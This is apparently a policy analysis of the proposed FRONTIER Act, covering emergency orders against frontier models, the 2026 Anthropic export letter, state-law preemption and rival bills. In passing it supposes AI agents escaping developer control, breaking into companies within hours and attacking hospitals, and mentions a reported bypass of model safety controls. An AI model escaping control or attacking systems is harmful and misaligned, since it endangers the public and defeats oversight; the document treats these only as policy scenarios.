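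The case for keeping judges out at first is that wrongly releasing a model could kill thousands of people, which is far worse than the money lost by wrongly suspending one for six weeks. But review can be quick. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. Congress could create a similar check without letting a developer delay an order for months.

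### Copies, successors and penalties

An emergency order would cover modified versions of the restricted model, including those the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. Otherwise, the developer could make a small change and release the model under another name. The order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. Both rules would apply unless the order provides otherwise.

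The rule on later models may be too broad. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order could also stop a successor in which the developer had already fixed the problem. The developer would then have to ask the Secretary to lift that part of the order.

In another respect, the rule is too narrow. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. If the developer had already published the model's weights, the order would probably not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy on their own computers. The Secretary could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not recall the ones already downloaded, so an emergency order against such a model is useful mainly before release.

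Anyone bound by an order who violated it could be fined up to $10 million for each day of the violation. That is ten times the bill's usual maximum, but a model earning $5 billion a year brings in nearly $14 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop a determined company. The criminal penalties probably matter more, since a person who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to break it, could face up to 10 years in prison. The Attorney General could also get a court order requiring compliance without the usual need to prove that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

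### The only federal route

Only section 8 would allow any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would provide this authority unless it expressly referred to section 8. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

Without this exclusivity clause, a Secretary could avoid the hearings and time limits by using another law with fewer safeguards. The clause would also weaken any claim that the President has inherent power to act. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, partly because Congress had considered giving presidents that power and decided not to.

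But the clause could also delay a legitimate response. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control at night and starts attacking hospitals. FBI agents with a warrant could be barred from shutting down its servers until the Secretary issued an order, unless they could show they were acting against a crime rather than a catastrophic risk. Congress should explicitly exempt ordinary law enforcement.

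It would also need to reconcile the clause with other bills. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of causing catastrophic harm. If both bills passed as written, developers would have a good argument that the department could not use its new power in the most urgent cases. The clause should also name the revision's corrective orders, so that a developer could not escape one by arguing that the risk had become imminent.

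### Would the clause have stopped the Anthropic letter?

The obvious test case is the export control order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed it in a letter to the company, and Reuters and Bloomberg saw copies. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the Bloomberg story in News Times, reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

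*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had regularly used such letters for chip sales to China, but had never issued one nearly this broad.

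The letter clearly restricted deployment, but whether the exclusivity clause would have applied depends on the reason for the restriction. According to the Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Espionage is not a catastrophic risk under the July bill. Help in building a cyber weapon could be one, but only if a single attack might do enough harm to meet the bill's definition.

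The clause therefore probably would not have stopped the letter as Lutnick wrote it. Anthropic said officials were concerned about a way to bypass the models' safety controls, so it could have argued that their real worry was catastrophic cyberattacks. The clause covers actions based even "in substantial part" on such a worry. But judges are usually reluctant to question whether a stated national security reason is the real one.

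This is a serious loophole. Officials would have to follow section 8 if they named a catastrophic risk as their reason, but they could avoid it by citing foreign intelligence and using export controls. Congress could mostly close the loophole by extending the clause to any export rule that covers a model's users in general, while still letting the department block sales to particular foreign buyers.

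Section 8 would have given the Secretary another way to impose much the same restriction, because an order could apply to a category of people such as foreign nationals. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether export laws let the government control the mere use of a model, and Section 8 would have settled them. But the Secretary would have had to identify an imminent catastrophic risk, state the criteria for lifting the order and defend it at a hearing.

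A hearing under section 8 might not have been faster, since it could take 40 days. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it later withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). But the negotiations left the terms unclear to the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which the second letter did not explain.

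The July bill would not entirely prevent such private deals. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a company could settle during the first 45 days without the public learning of the order. Informal requests are even harder to control. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 was never enforceable, so making such requests "unenforceable" would change nothing.

### Would an order come too late?

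An emergency order cannot undo what a model has already done. If a terrorist got working instructions for a pathogen from a model in March, he would still have them after the government suspended the model in April. Hacking can do harm even sooner, since AI agents may break into a company within hours, before anyone in government knows they have escaped.

This is a good reason to set rules in advance. In the September letter that ARI published, a coalition asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. It also called for more examination of models before deployment, including internal deployment. The July bill would not require companies to wait for an IVO's tests before releasing a model.

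The Secretary can order a model stopped before it causes harm. The order requires only a preliminary determination, can apply during training, and can take effect within hours in an urgent case. This power would help if officials learned of the danger in time. But corrective orders are much better suited to the more common problem of a weakness that is serious but not urgent. With both powers, officials could first require a better filter, then suspend the model only if the developer refused and the danger grew.

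### Could an administration misuse the power?

The order against Anthropic also shows why developers might fear section 8. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting it. There is no proof of that, but the Commerce official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

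An emergency order would not need one either. The President can also fire the Secretary at will. An administration that wanted to punish a company could impose a provisional order on weak evidence, and the company could lose weeks of sales, and perhaps its biggest customers, before a judge reviewed the case. The company could claim that the order was retaliation for its political views, but the bill's exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to section 8 and to the Secretary's authority, and may not cover a challenge to the administration's motive.

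Still, an administration can already do much of this with fewer limits. Section 8 would require written reasons and quick notice to Congress, and would stop the Secretary from repeating a provisional order on the same facts. These are improvements if the exclusivity clause keeps officials from using other laws instead. Fast outside review of provisional orders would do the most to make abuse harder.

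Favouritism is harder to detect than punishment. The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, even after an IVO makes its mandatory 72-hour referral. A Secretary could ignore a warning about a company with friends in the White House without having to explain why. Congress could require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days and send a copy to the same committees that receive the orders.

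## What would happen to state AI laws?

The exclusivity clause in section 8 limits only federal officials. Section 9 of the July bill limits the states. Under the House of Representatives text, no state or local government could adopt or enforce a rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, including their test results
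- outside audits and assessments of that work
- reporting safety and security incidents to a government.

States would keep laws that don't single out AI developers, such as negligence law. They could also regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for the AI systems that state governments buy. For example, a state could still stop landlords from screening tenants with a biased model, or make a chatbot company check its users' ages.

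States could use their purchasing power to get developers to publish more about their safety tests. California, for example, could refuse to buy from any developer that publishes less than the state wants. A developer could turn down the contract, but few would want to lose such a large customer.

### How far the three areas reach

The limits on state disclosure and audit rules are fairly narrow because they depend on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only frontier models. A state could therefore still require safety disclosures from the developer of a specialised biological model, which the federal rules would not cover.

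The limit on incident reporting is much broader. It applies to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size for the model or the harm. For example, a state might require companies that build medical chatbots to tell its health department when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The July bill would not require such reports, but it seems to stop the state from requiring them. A court might read the limit more narrowly because the heading refers to "frontier AI incident reporting". Congress could remove the doubt by adding "frontier" to the rule itself.

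None of the three areas includes direct safety rules, which is strange because Congress would be leaving states their strongest powers while taking away milder ones. A state could apparently require developers to isolate AI agents during tests, but could not require them to report an agent that escaped. It could apparently even ban the release of a model that failed a biological weapons test. Developers would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and courts sometimes strike down state laws on that ground.

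### The meaning of "new"

California, New York and Illinois had already enacted frontier AI laws before the House introduced the July bill. Whether those laws would remain in force depends largely on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define.

It could refer to time, in which case states could keep enforcing the laws they already had but could not add to them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws", which fits this reading. The June draft would have stopped states from letting such laws "continue in effect", according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The July bill dropped those words, which also fits this reading.

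Alternatively, an obligation could count as "new" if it goes beyond what federal law requires, regardless of when the state imposed it. Under this reading, a state law that exactly repeated the federal duties would survive, but any extra duty would not. The ban covers enforcing state rules as well as adopting them, which fits this reading. The clause also gives no cut-off date, though one would be expected if it protected older laws.

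The sponsors evidently wanted the clause to apply to existing state laws. A summary from Lori Trahan's office describes it as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A judge might give the summary some weight, but it is not part of the law. Courts seem somewhat more likely to adopt the second reading, though litigation could take years. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that lists the statutes it means to displace.

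Even under the reading that protects existing laws, states might be unable to fix gaps in them. California's SB 53, for example, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. If California had not closed that gap before the July bill took effect, it probably could not do so afterward, because a broader reporting duty would be new.

### The three state laws

California acted first, in September 2025. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and respect whistleblower protections (Center Forward, 2026). New York's RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. All three use a threshold of 10^26 operations and require larger developers to publish a frontier AI framework.

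The table compares them with the July bill, relying mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the state laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, and an IVO for the very largest |
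| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

The July bill is stricter than the state laws on outside checks. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. No state requires anyone to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and none of these laws has anything like the July bill's emergency orders. The bill would also require reports of incidents that hurt nobody, which the state laws often do not.

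The July bill and the state laws each cover some companies that the other does not. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the July bill but not under the state laws. A software company that earns $3 billion a year, spends $600 million on AI over three years and trains one frontier model would have to publish a framework in all three states and hire an auditor in Illinois. Under the July bill, it would be in the lowest tier and have to do neither. If section 9 also displaced the state laws, the company would face less oversight than it does now.

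Whether the federal or state penalty would be larger depends on the violation. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million under the July bill, but only $1 million in California if a court counted the delay as one violation. A developer that filed an incident report one day late for the second time could owe $3 million in New York and $1 million under the July bill. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the daily federal penalty may be weaker overall, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. That seems doubtful for large companies, because their most expensive violations would probably last for months.

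The July bill is weakest on whistleblowers. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, it does not protect them from retaliation, require developers to tell employees about their rights, or require developers to give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

### What would be left of SB 53?

Suppose the courts decide that "new" covers any duty beyond the federal ones. The parts of SB 53 would then fare differently:

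- California could no longer make developers publish frameworks or reports on new models under its own rules. Developers would publish the federal versions instead.
- Incident reports to the state would end, because even an identical report sent to a second government is an extra duty.
- The whistleblower protections should survive. Protecting an employee from dismissal is not a rule about disclosure by the developer, outside audits or incident reports.
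- California's yearly review of the law's definitions could continue, since it puts no obligation on developers, but it would have little left to improve.

The duty to follow a published framework is harder to classify. Following a safety plan is different from disclosing it, so this duty might fall outside section 9. But SB 53 also requires developers to write the framework they must follow, and a court might decide that section 9 covers both duties or neither.

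The July bill would leave alone two other California laws because neither concerns catastrophic risk. AB 2013 makes developers post summaries of their training data, and SB 942 makes larger AI companies watermark generated images, audio and video. The June draft would have displaced both at least partly, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's answers to questions about that draft. The July bill would also leave alone state programmes for voluntary verification, such as the one California created in SB 813, because developers don't have to join.

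### A gap before the federal rules begin

Section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but many of the federal duties would begin much later. If the President signed the bill on 1 July 2027, California could lose its power to require frameworks that day, but developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish the frameworks required by federal law. The Under Secretary would have until 28 December 2027 to set up the system for receiving incident reports.

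If thieves stole a model's weights in September 2027, the developer could argue that it no longer had to tell California and had no federal system for reporting the theft. The requirement to report to law enforcement within 24 hours would apply only if the theft put people in imminent danger.

In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked the bill's sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Even supporters of a single national rule should accept this easy change, because without it a slow or underfunded federal office would leave developers with fewer duties than they have today.

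### Three versions of preemption

The sponsors have changed their approach to state laws twice in less than six months.

| Version | State laws it would displace | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model | Three years |
| July bill | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date |
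| November revision | Laws less protective than the federal one | Not yet clear |

Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, turning their main ideas into national rules. Opponents focused on what states would lose. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that it would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

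The draft's dividing line was also hard to apply. It protected state laws on what happens after a model is deployed, but many laws affect both development and deployment. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a chatbot law would probably have survived if it regulated only how a company offered its chatbot to the public. But a developer could have argued that the law regulated development if complying meant training or testing the model differently. The July bill mostly avoids this problem by listing subjects instead of stages.

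The July bill removed the three-year limit. ARI objected that this would restrict states permanently. That is a slight exaggeration, since Congress could always change the law, but Congress often fails to act. With an end date, states would regain their powers unless Congress intervened, whereas a weak federal rule without one can stay in place for decades because nobody has the votes to replace it.

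The November revision would make the federal law a minimum standard, an arrangement called floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that state laws that protect the public more than the bill does would survive. It also reported on 29 November that Trahan had not released the full text. New York could presumably keep its $3 million penalty, and Illinois could keep auditing the software company in the earlier example.

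The main difficulty is deciding which laws are more protective. A state law that required developers to publish every detail of their tests for biological weapons risks would give more information to terrorists as well as the public. A state law that covered more companies than the federal law but gave them longer to report incidents might be stronger or weaker overall. It makes more sense to compare each duty separately, so that the state keeps its wider coverage and the shorter federal deadline still applies to every company the federal law covers.

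Federal health privacy law lets states keep "more stringent" privacy rules, and its regulations list what counts as more stringent, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. The FRONTIER Act could include a similar list.

### The case for one national rule

In an announcement from the Office of Jay Obernolte, the sponsors presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. A developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so one state's rules can affect customers everywhere. If California required one kind of safety test and Texas another, the developer would have to run both, and voters in the other states would have no say in either.

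The White House has made the same argument more forcefully. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

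The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with. The July bill would supply one, but it would also create audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders, which is probably more regulation than the White House wanted when it asked for a minimal burden.

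The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

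The figure also has little to do with the FRONTIER Act. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, by CCIA's count. Most state AI laws don't concern catastrophic risk and would survive section 9. The relevant cost is the cost of following several frontier AI laws at once. If each extra state law cost a developer $3 million a year, ten would cost $30 million, which is less than 1 percent of yearly AI spending for a company that only just meets the top tier's spending test.

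Incident reporting is a better example of harmful duplication. During a break-in, the engineers trying to stop an AI agent might also have to help prepare reports for several states, each with its own form and definition of an incident. Congress could solve this without displacing the state laws if it let developers meet any state's reporting rule by sending that state a copy of the federal report. The state could still ask for more information later.

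### The case for leaving room for states

States have a much better record than Congress of acting on frontier AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Had the moratorium passed, California could not have enforced the law it enacted that September. Congress would also have had less state law to draw on. Most of the transparency and reporting rules in the June draft closely follow the state laws, and the July bill kept those rules.

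States have also improved on each other's work. New York shortened California's 15-day deadline, and Illinois added audits. A federal rule that no state could exceed would stop this process for the subjects it covers. If researchers later discovered that a new kind of test gives early warning of a model escaping control, the November revision would let one state require developers to publish their results on that test, and other states could see whether it helped. Under the July bill, everyone would have to wait for federal officials to act.

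State AI laws have been less chaotic than critics feared. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and in proposals elsewhere. Companies can use much of the same paperwork in every state.

This could change if states began to require different safeguards inside the models. The Clean Air Act lets states set stricter pollution limits for factories but generally stops them from setting their own standards for new cars, with an exception for California. A manufacturer would struggle to build a different car for each state. Differing state rules on how to build a model would pose a similar problem, while differing rules on disclosure and audits would cost companies much less to follow. The July bill gets this backwards because it would mainly restrict state rules on disclosure and audits.

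The November revision therefore seems better than the July clause, at least for these subjects. It gives developers a common minimum and lets states respond if it proves too weak. It may also be easier to defend politically now. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress would override stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

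### Enforcement by state attorneys general

Under the July bill, states would lose some power to write rules, but attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the federal ones. Trahan's office defended the same arrangement in the June draft by saying it stops the federal government from being "a single point of failure". This is a good reason, because an administration might be friendly with a developer or have other priorities, and a state could then bring the case itself.

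The state would normally have to notify the federal Attorney General before suing. The Attorney General could join the case or bring a separate one. A separate federal case would pause the state's claims over the same violations, and the state could resume them only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

This prevents two governments from pursuing a company over the same conduct at the same time, but it also lets the federal government protect a developer. Suppose California sued over a missing audit and sought $60 million. The U.S. Attorney General could file a similar case and settle it for $1 million in a binding judgment, which would probably end California's case too. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge approved it.

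The bill has no similar rule for cases brought by several states. It is unclear whether a developer sued by ten attorneys general over one late report would owe one fine or ten. Developers have a fair complaint, and the bill should say that each violation leads to only one fine.

State attorneys general would have no role in enforcing emergency orders, because only the federal Attorney General could go to court to enforce them. They also might not see full assessment reports, because one provision lets them receive the reports that IVOs write but another gives them redacted copies.

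State attorneys general would opt in under the Under Secretary's regulations, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. If the Under Secretary never did, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in and that no state could sue. States might then lose their own laws without gaining any power to enforce the federal one. Congress should replace "may" with "shall" and set a deadline, as the bill does for the licensing rules.

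## How far has the bill got, and what are the alternatives?

The July bill is still at its first stage in Congress. As of 9 September 2026, the House of Representatives record lists only its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. The Energy and Commerce Committee has the main responsibility. The Science, Space, and Technology Committee considers the parts within its field, for a period decided by the Speaker.

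The next step would be a markup, a session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full House. Subramanyam pushed for one in September, but it does not seem to have happened. Even if the committee had approved the bill, it might not have reached the House floor soon. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

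### Pressure in September

OpenAI became the bill's most prominent industry supporter on 15 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that the company supported parts of it, including the independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had backed state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

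OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill, so it remains free to oppose others, such as the emergency orders or the daily fines. It also stood to gain, because a federal requirement would apply to its main rivals as well. Still, its support makes it harder for other developers to argue that compulsory assessment is unworkable.

The next day, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter asking House leaders to respond urgently to the recent AI incidents. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists ten signers, three of them Republicans: Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Ted Lieu also signed, although he had rejected the sponsors' June draft as a basis for talks.

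The letter asked leaders to advance the dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, and others ready for committees to consider. That request could include the FRONTIER Act, but it did not commit the signers to supporting the bill. Two of them, Beyer and Sara Jacobs of California, later wrote a competing bill.

### Who supports the November revision?

Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, called the November revision "her updated" FRONTIER Act. The full text was still unpublished in late November, so most judgements of the revision rest on a summary.

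Obernolte has not joined the revised bill. Trahan has said that the two are still talking, but Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that he was "not formally on the new bill". They also called the SAFE AI Act, Beyer and Jacobs's proposal, the only bipartisan one of the three main frontier AI bills. That implies Franklin and Houchin, the July bill's other Republican sponsors, have not joined the revision either. Peters's and Subramanyam's positions are less clear, though Subramanyam had asked for tougher language on containing models, so he has a reason to like the direction of the changes.

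Obernolte's absence is unsurprising. The July bill offered Republicans a single national standard in return for federal oversight, but the revision gives up much of that standard by letting stronger state laws survive. It also adds corrective orders, which increase the government's power over developers. Obernolte said in July that regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance. He may decide that the revised bill no longer meets that condition.

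Trahan cannot replace the text of the July bill on her own. She could introduce her changes as a separate bill, or a committee could adopt them as an amendment. An amendment would need a majority on the committee, which Republicans control until January.

### What happens in January 2027?

Every bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act under a new number, and the committees would start from the beginning. The sponsors could reuse the text and the comments they have received.

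In theory, Congress could still pass the bill in December. Leaders sometimes attach a smaller bill to one that must pass, such as the annual defence bill, so that the smaller bill may not need its own vote. But the sponsors would first have to agree on which version to attach, and apparently they have not.

Democrats will control Congress from January and will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and markups. Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main responsibility for her bill, so she will be in the majority there. A Democratic majority is also much more likely to accept the revision's approach to state laws.

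But it cannot pass the bill alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trahan will still need support from Republicans, and probably from the White House, even though she no longer needs a Republican committee chair.

Some Republicans may see a political reason to help the bill. Hashim and colleagues point to an article by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, arguing that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Preemption will probably be the hardest issue, because the administration wants to override state laws and the November revision would keep many of them.

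### Supporters and critics

Most public reactions concern the July bill. The table gives the main reason for each. It draws largely on statements collected by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a collection that favoured supporters.

| Who | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supports parts | Wants outside assessment to be compulsory |
| Charlie Bullock, Institute for Law & AI | Supports, wants fixes | Considers it the best AI safety bill anywhere |
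| Anton Leicht, Carnegie Endowment | Supports | It would show how companies use models in-house |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Supports | It regulates a handful of companies and leaves the rest alone |
| Public Knowledge, a consumer group | Supports | The sponsors addressed its criticisms of the June draft |
| Secure AI Now, a safety group | Supports, with reservations | It builds on the state laws |
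| Encode AI, a safety group | Welcomes it, wants changes | It improves on the June draft, but important issues remain |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Wants major changes | Companies should not set their own safety rules |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Wants one national rule | It expects state laws to slow the adoption of AI |
| White House | Wants a lighter national standard | It says that state rules burden developers |

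Bullock's view changed the most. In his July commentary, he judged the June draft "net-negative as written" because it would have displaced so many state laws. After the sponsors narrowed that part, he called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought it would be difficult to pass.

Some supporters want more than the July bill offers. Public Knowledge backed it, and Trahan called that support "critical" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But Public Knowledge and Encode AI, another supporter, also signed the September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI. The signers called for binding federal standards and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The two groups therefore seem to support the July bill as a first step, much as Subramanyam had described it.

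The November revision may please these groups but lose the support of others. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the July bill as "light-touch". The revision's corrective orders fit that description less well. Business groups that want a single rulebook also have less reason to support a bill that lets states add their own rules.

In October, Politico published a leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now, and that it put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The legal objection also applies, in a milder form, to the July bill, because its exclusivity clause would rule out some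 other federal ways to stop a model.

The White House's position is less clear. In March, before Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, it wanted a light national standard. By December, a White House group called the SI Force had set the 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Having asked for audits, the administration can hardly object to them in principle, but it may prefer arrangements that it can change without Congress, and the July bill would limit its freedom to do so.

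The sponsors could introduce a bill and gather endorsements, but only the Republican chairs of the two House committees could schedule a markup. The chairs have affected the bill's progress mainly by not scheduling one.

### Three bills compared

Two rivals to the FRONTIER Act appeared within weeks of the November revision. Jacobs, Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November, the same day Trahan released her summary. They followed it with a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package of AI safety measures.

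All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | November revision | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates? | IVOs, which the government could assign | IVOs | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
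| When? | At least every six months, if the July schedule stays | Before release | Before release or use inside the company |
| Does release need approval? | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | Yes | The government could block a model it found unacceptably dangerous |
| Do federal safety standards bind? | No | In effect, through the conditions for approval | Yes, the government would set them |
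| What happens to stronger state laws? | They survive | They survive | They survive |

The treatment of state law is the clearest change since the summer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will accept federal safety rules that leave stronger state rules in place.

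### Government evaluators or licensed ones?

The SAFE AI Act would avoid the main conflict of interest in the July bill, because a government evaluator does not need a developer's business.

The small number of developers strengthens the case for government evaluation. OpenAI had proposed a federal framework that assumed the country would build a new industry of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, suggested that with only about five frontier laboratories, evaluations run by the government could be faster and more independent.

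Money and staff are the obvious difficulties. At the earlier estimate of 24 evaluators per developer and $460,000 a year per evaluator, covering five developers would cost about $55 million a year, nearly four times CAISI's current budget. The government would also struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay.

Government evaluators would also be more exposed to political pressure than IVOs, although an administration could threaten an IVO's licence. One sensible combination would be for government staff to test models for dangers that involve classified information and for IVOs, assigned at random by the government, to assess everything else.

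### Should release need approval?

Schiff's bill grew out of a wish to put independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called the idea one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and said Congress should require it of all companies. The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

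Requiring approval differs most from giving the government a power to block when officials are slow. Suppose five developers each want to release four models a year, but the regulator has enough staff to decide on only 12 a year. If release needs approval, eight models have to wait, however safe they are. If the government only has a power to block, developers can release those eight before anyone in government has looked at them.

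It is better to wait too long than too little if one of the eight could help start a pandemic. But delay can also reduce safety. If a developer wanted to replace a model that gives dangerous answers with one that does not, an approval rule could keep the dangerous model in use for months. Congress could exempt changes that only strengthen a safeguard, or let a developer release them at once and seek approval afterwards.

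An approval rule would also make it easier for officials to put political pressure on companies. Under section 8 of the July bill, an official who wanted to punish a company would have to issue an order, give reasons and tell Congress. If the company needed approval, the official could just delay the decision. A deadline for each decision, with written reasons for any refusal, would reduce this risk.

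An understaffed regulator could also approve models without examining them properly, which would make approval meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of a similar problem in OpenAI's framework, where the check on new models would have been effective only if CAISI could keep up with every release.

The FRONTIER Act would avoid these delays, but customers might already be using a model by the time an IVO assessed it. The SAFE AI Act's approach seems better on this point. Evaluators would test a model before its release, and the Secretary would have to act only if they found it unacceptably dangerous. This approach would also cover the months when a company uses a model only in-house.

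### What else the SAFE AI Act would do

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses how fast AI improves. Its sponsors are responding to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Under the bill, CAISI could require a developer to set and follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

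The July bill has nothing similar. An emergency order requires an imminent risk, which a company that is speeding up its research may not yet pose.

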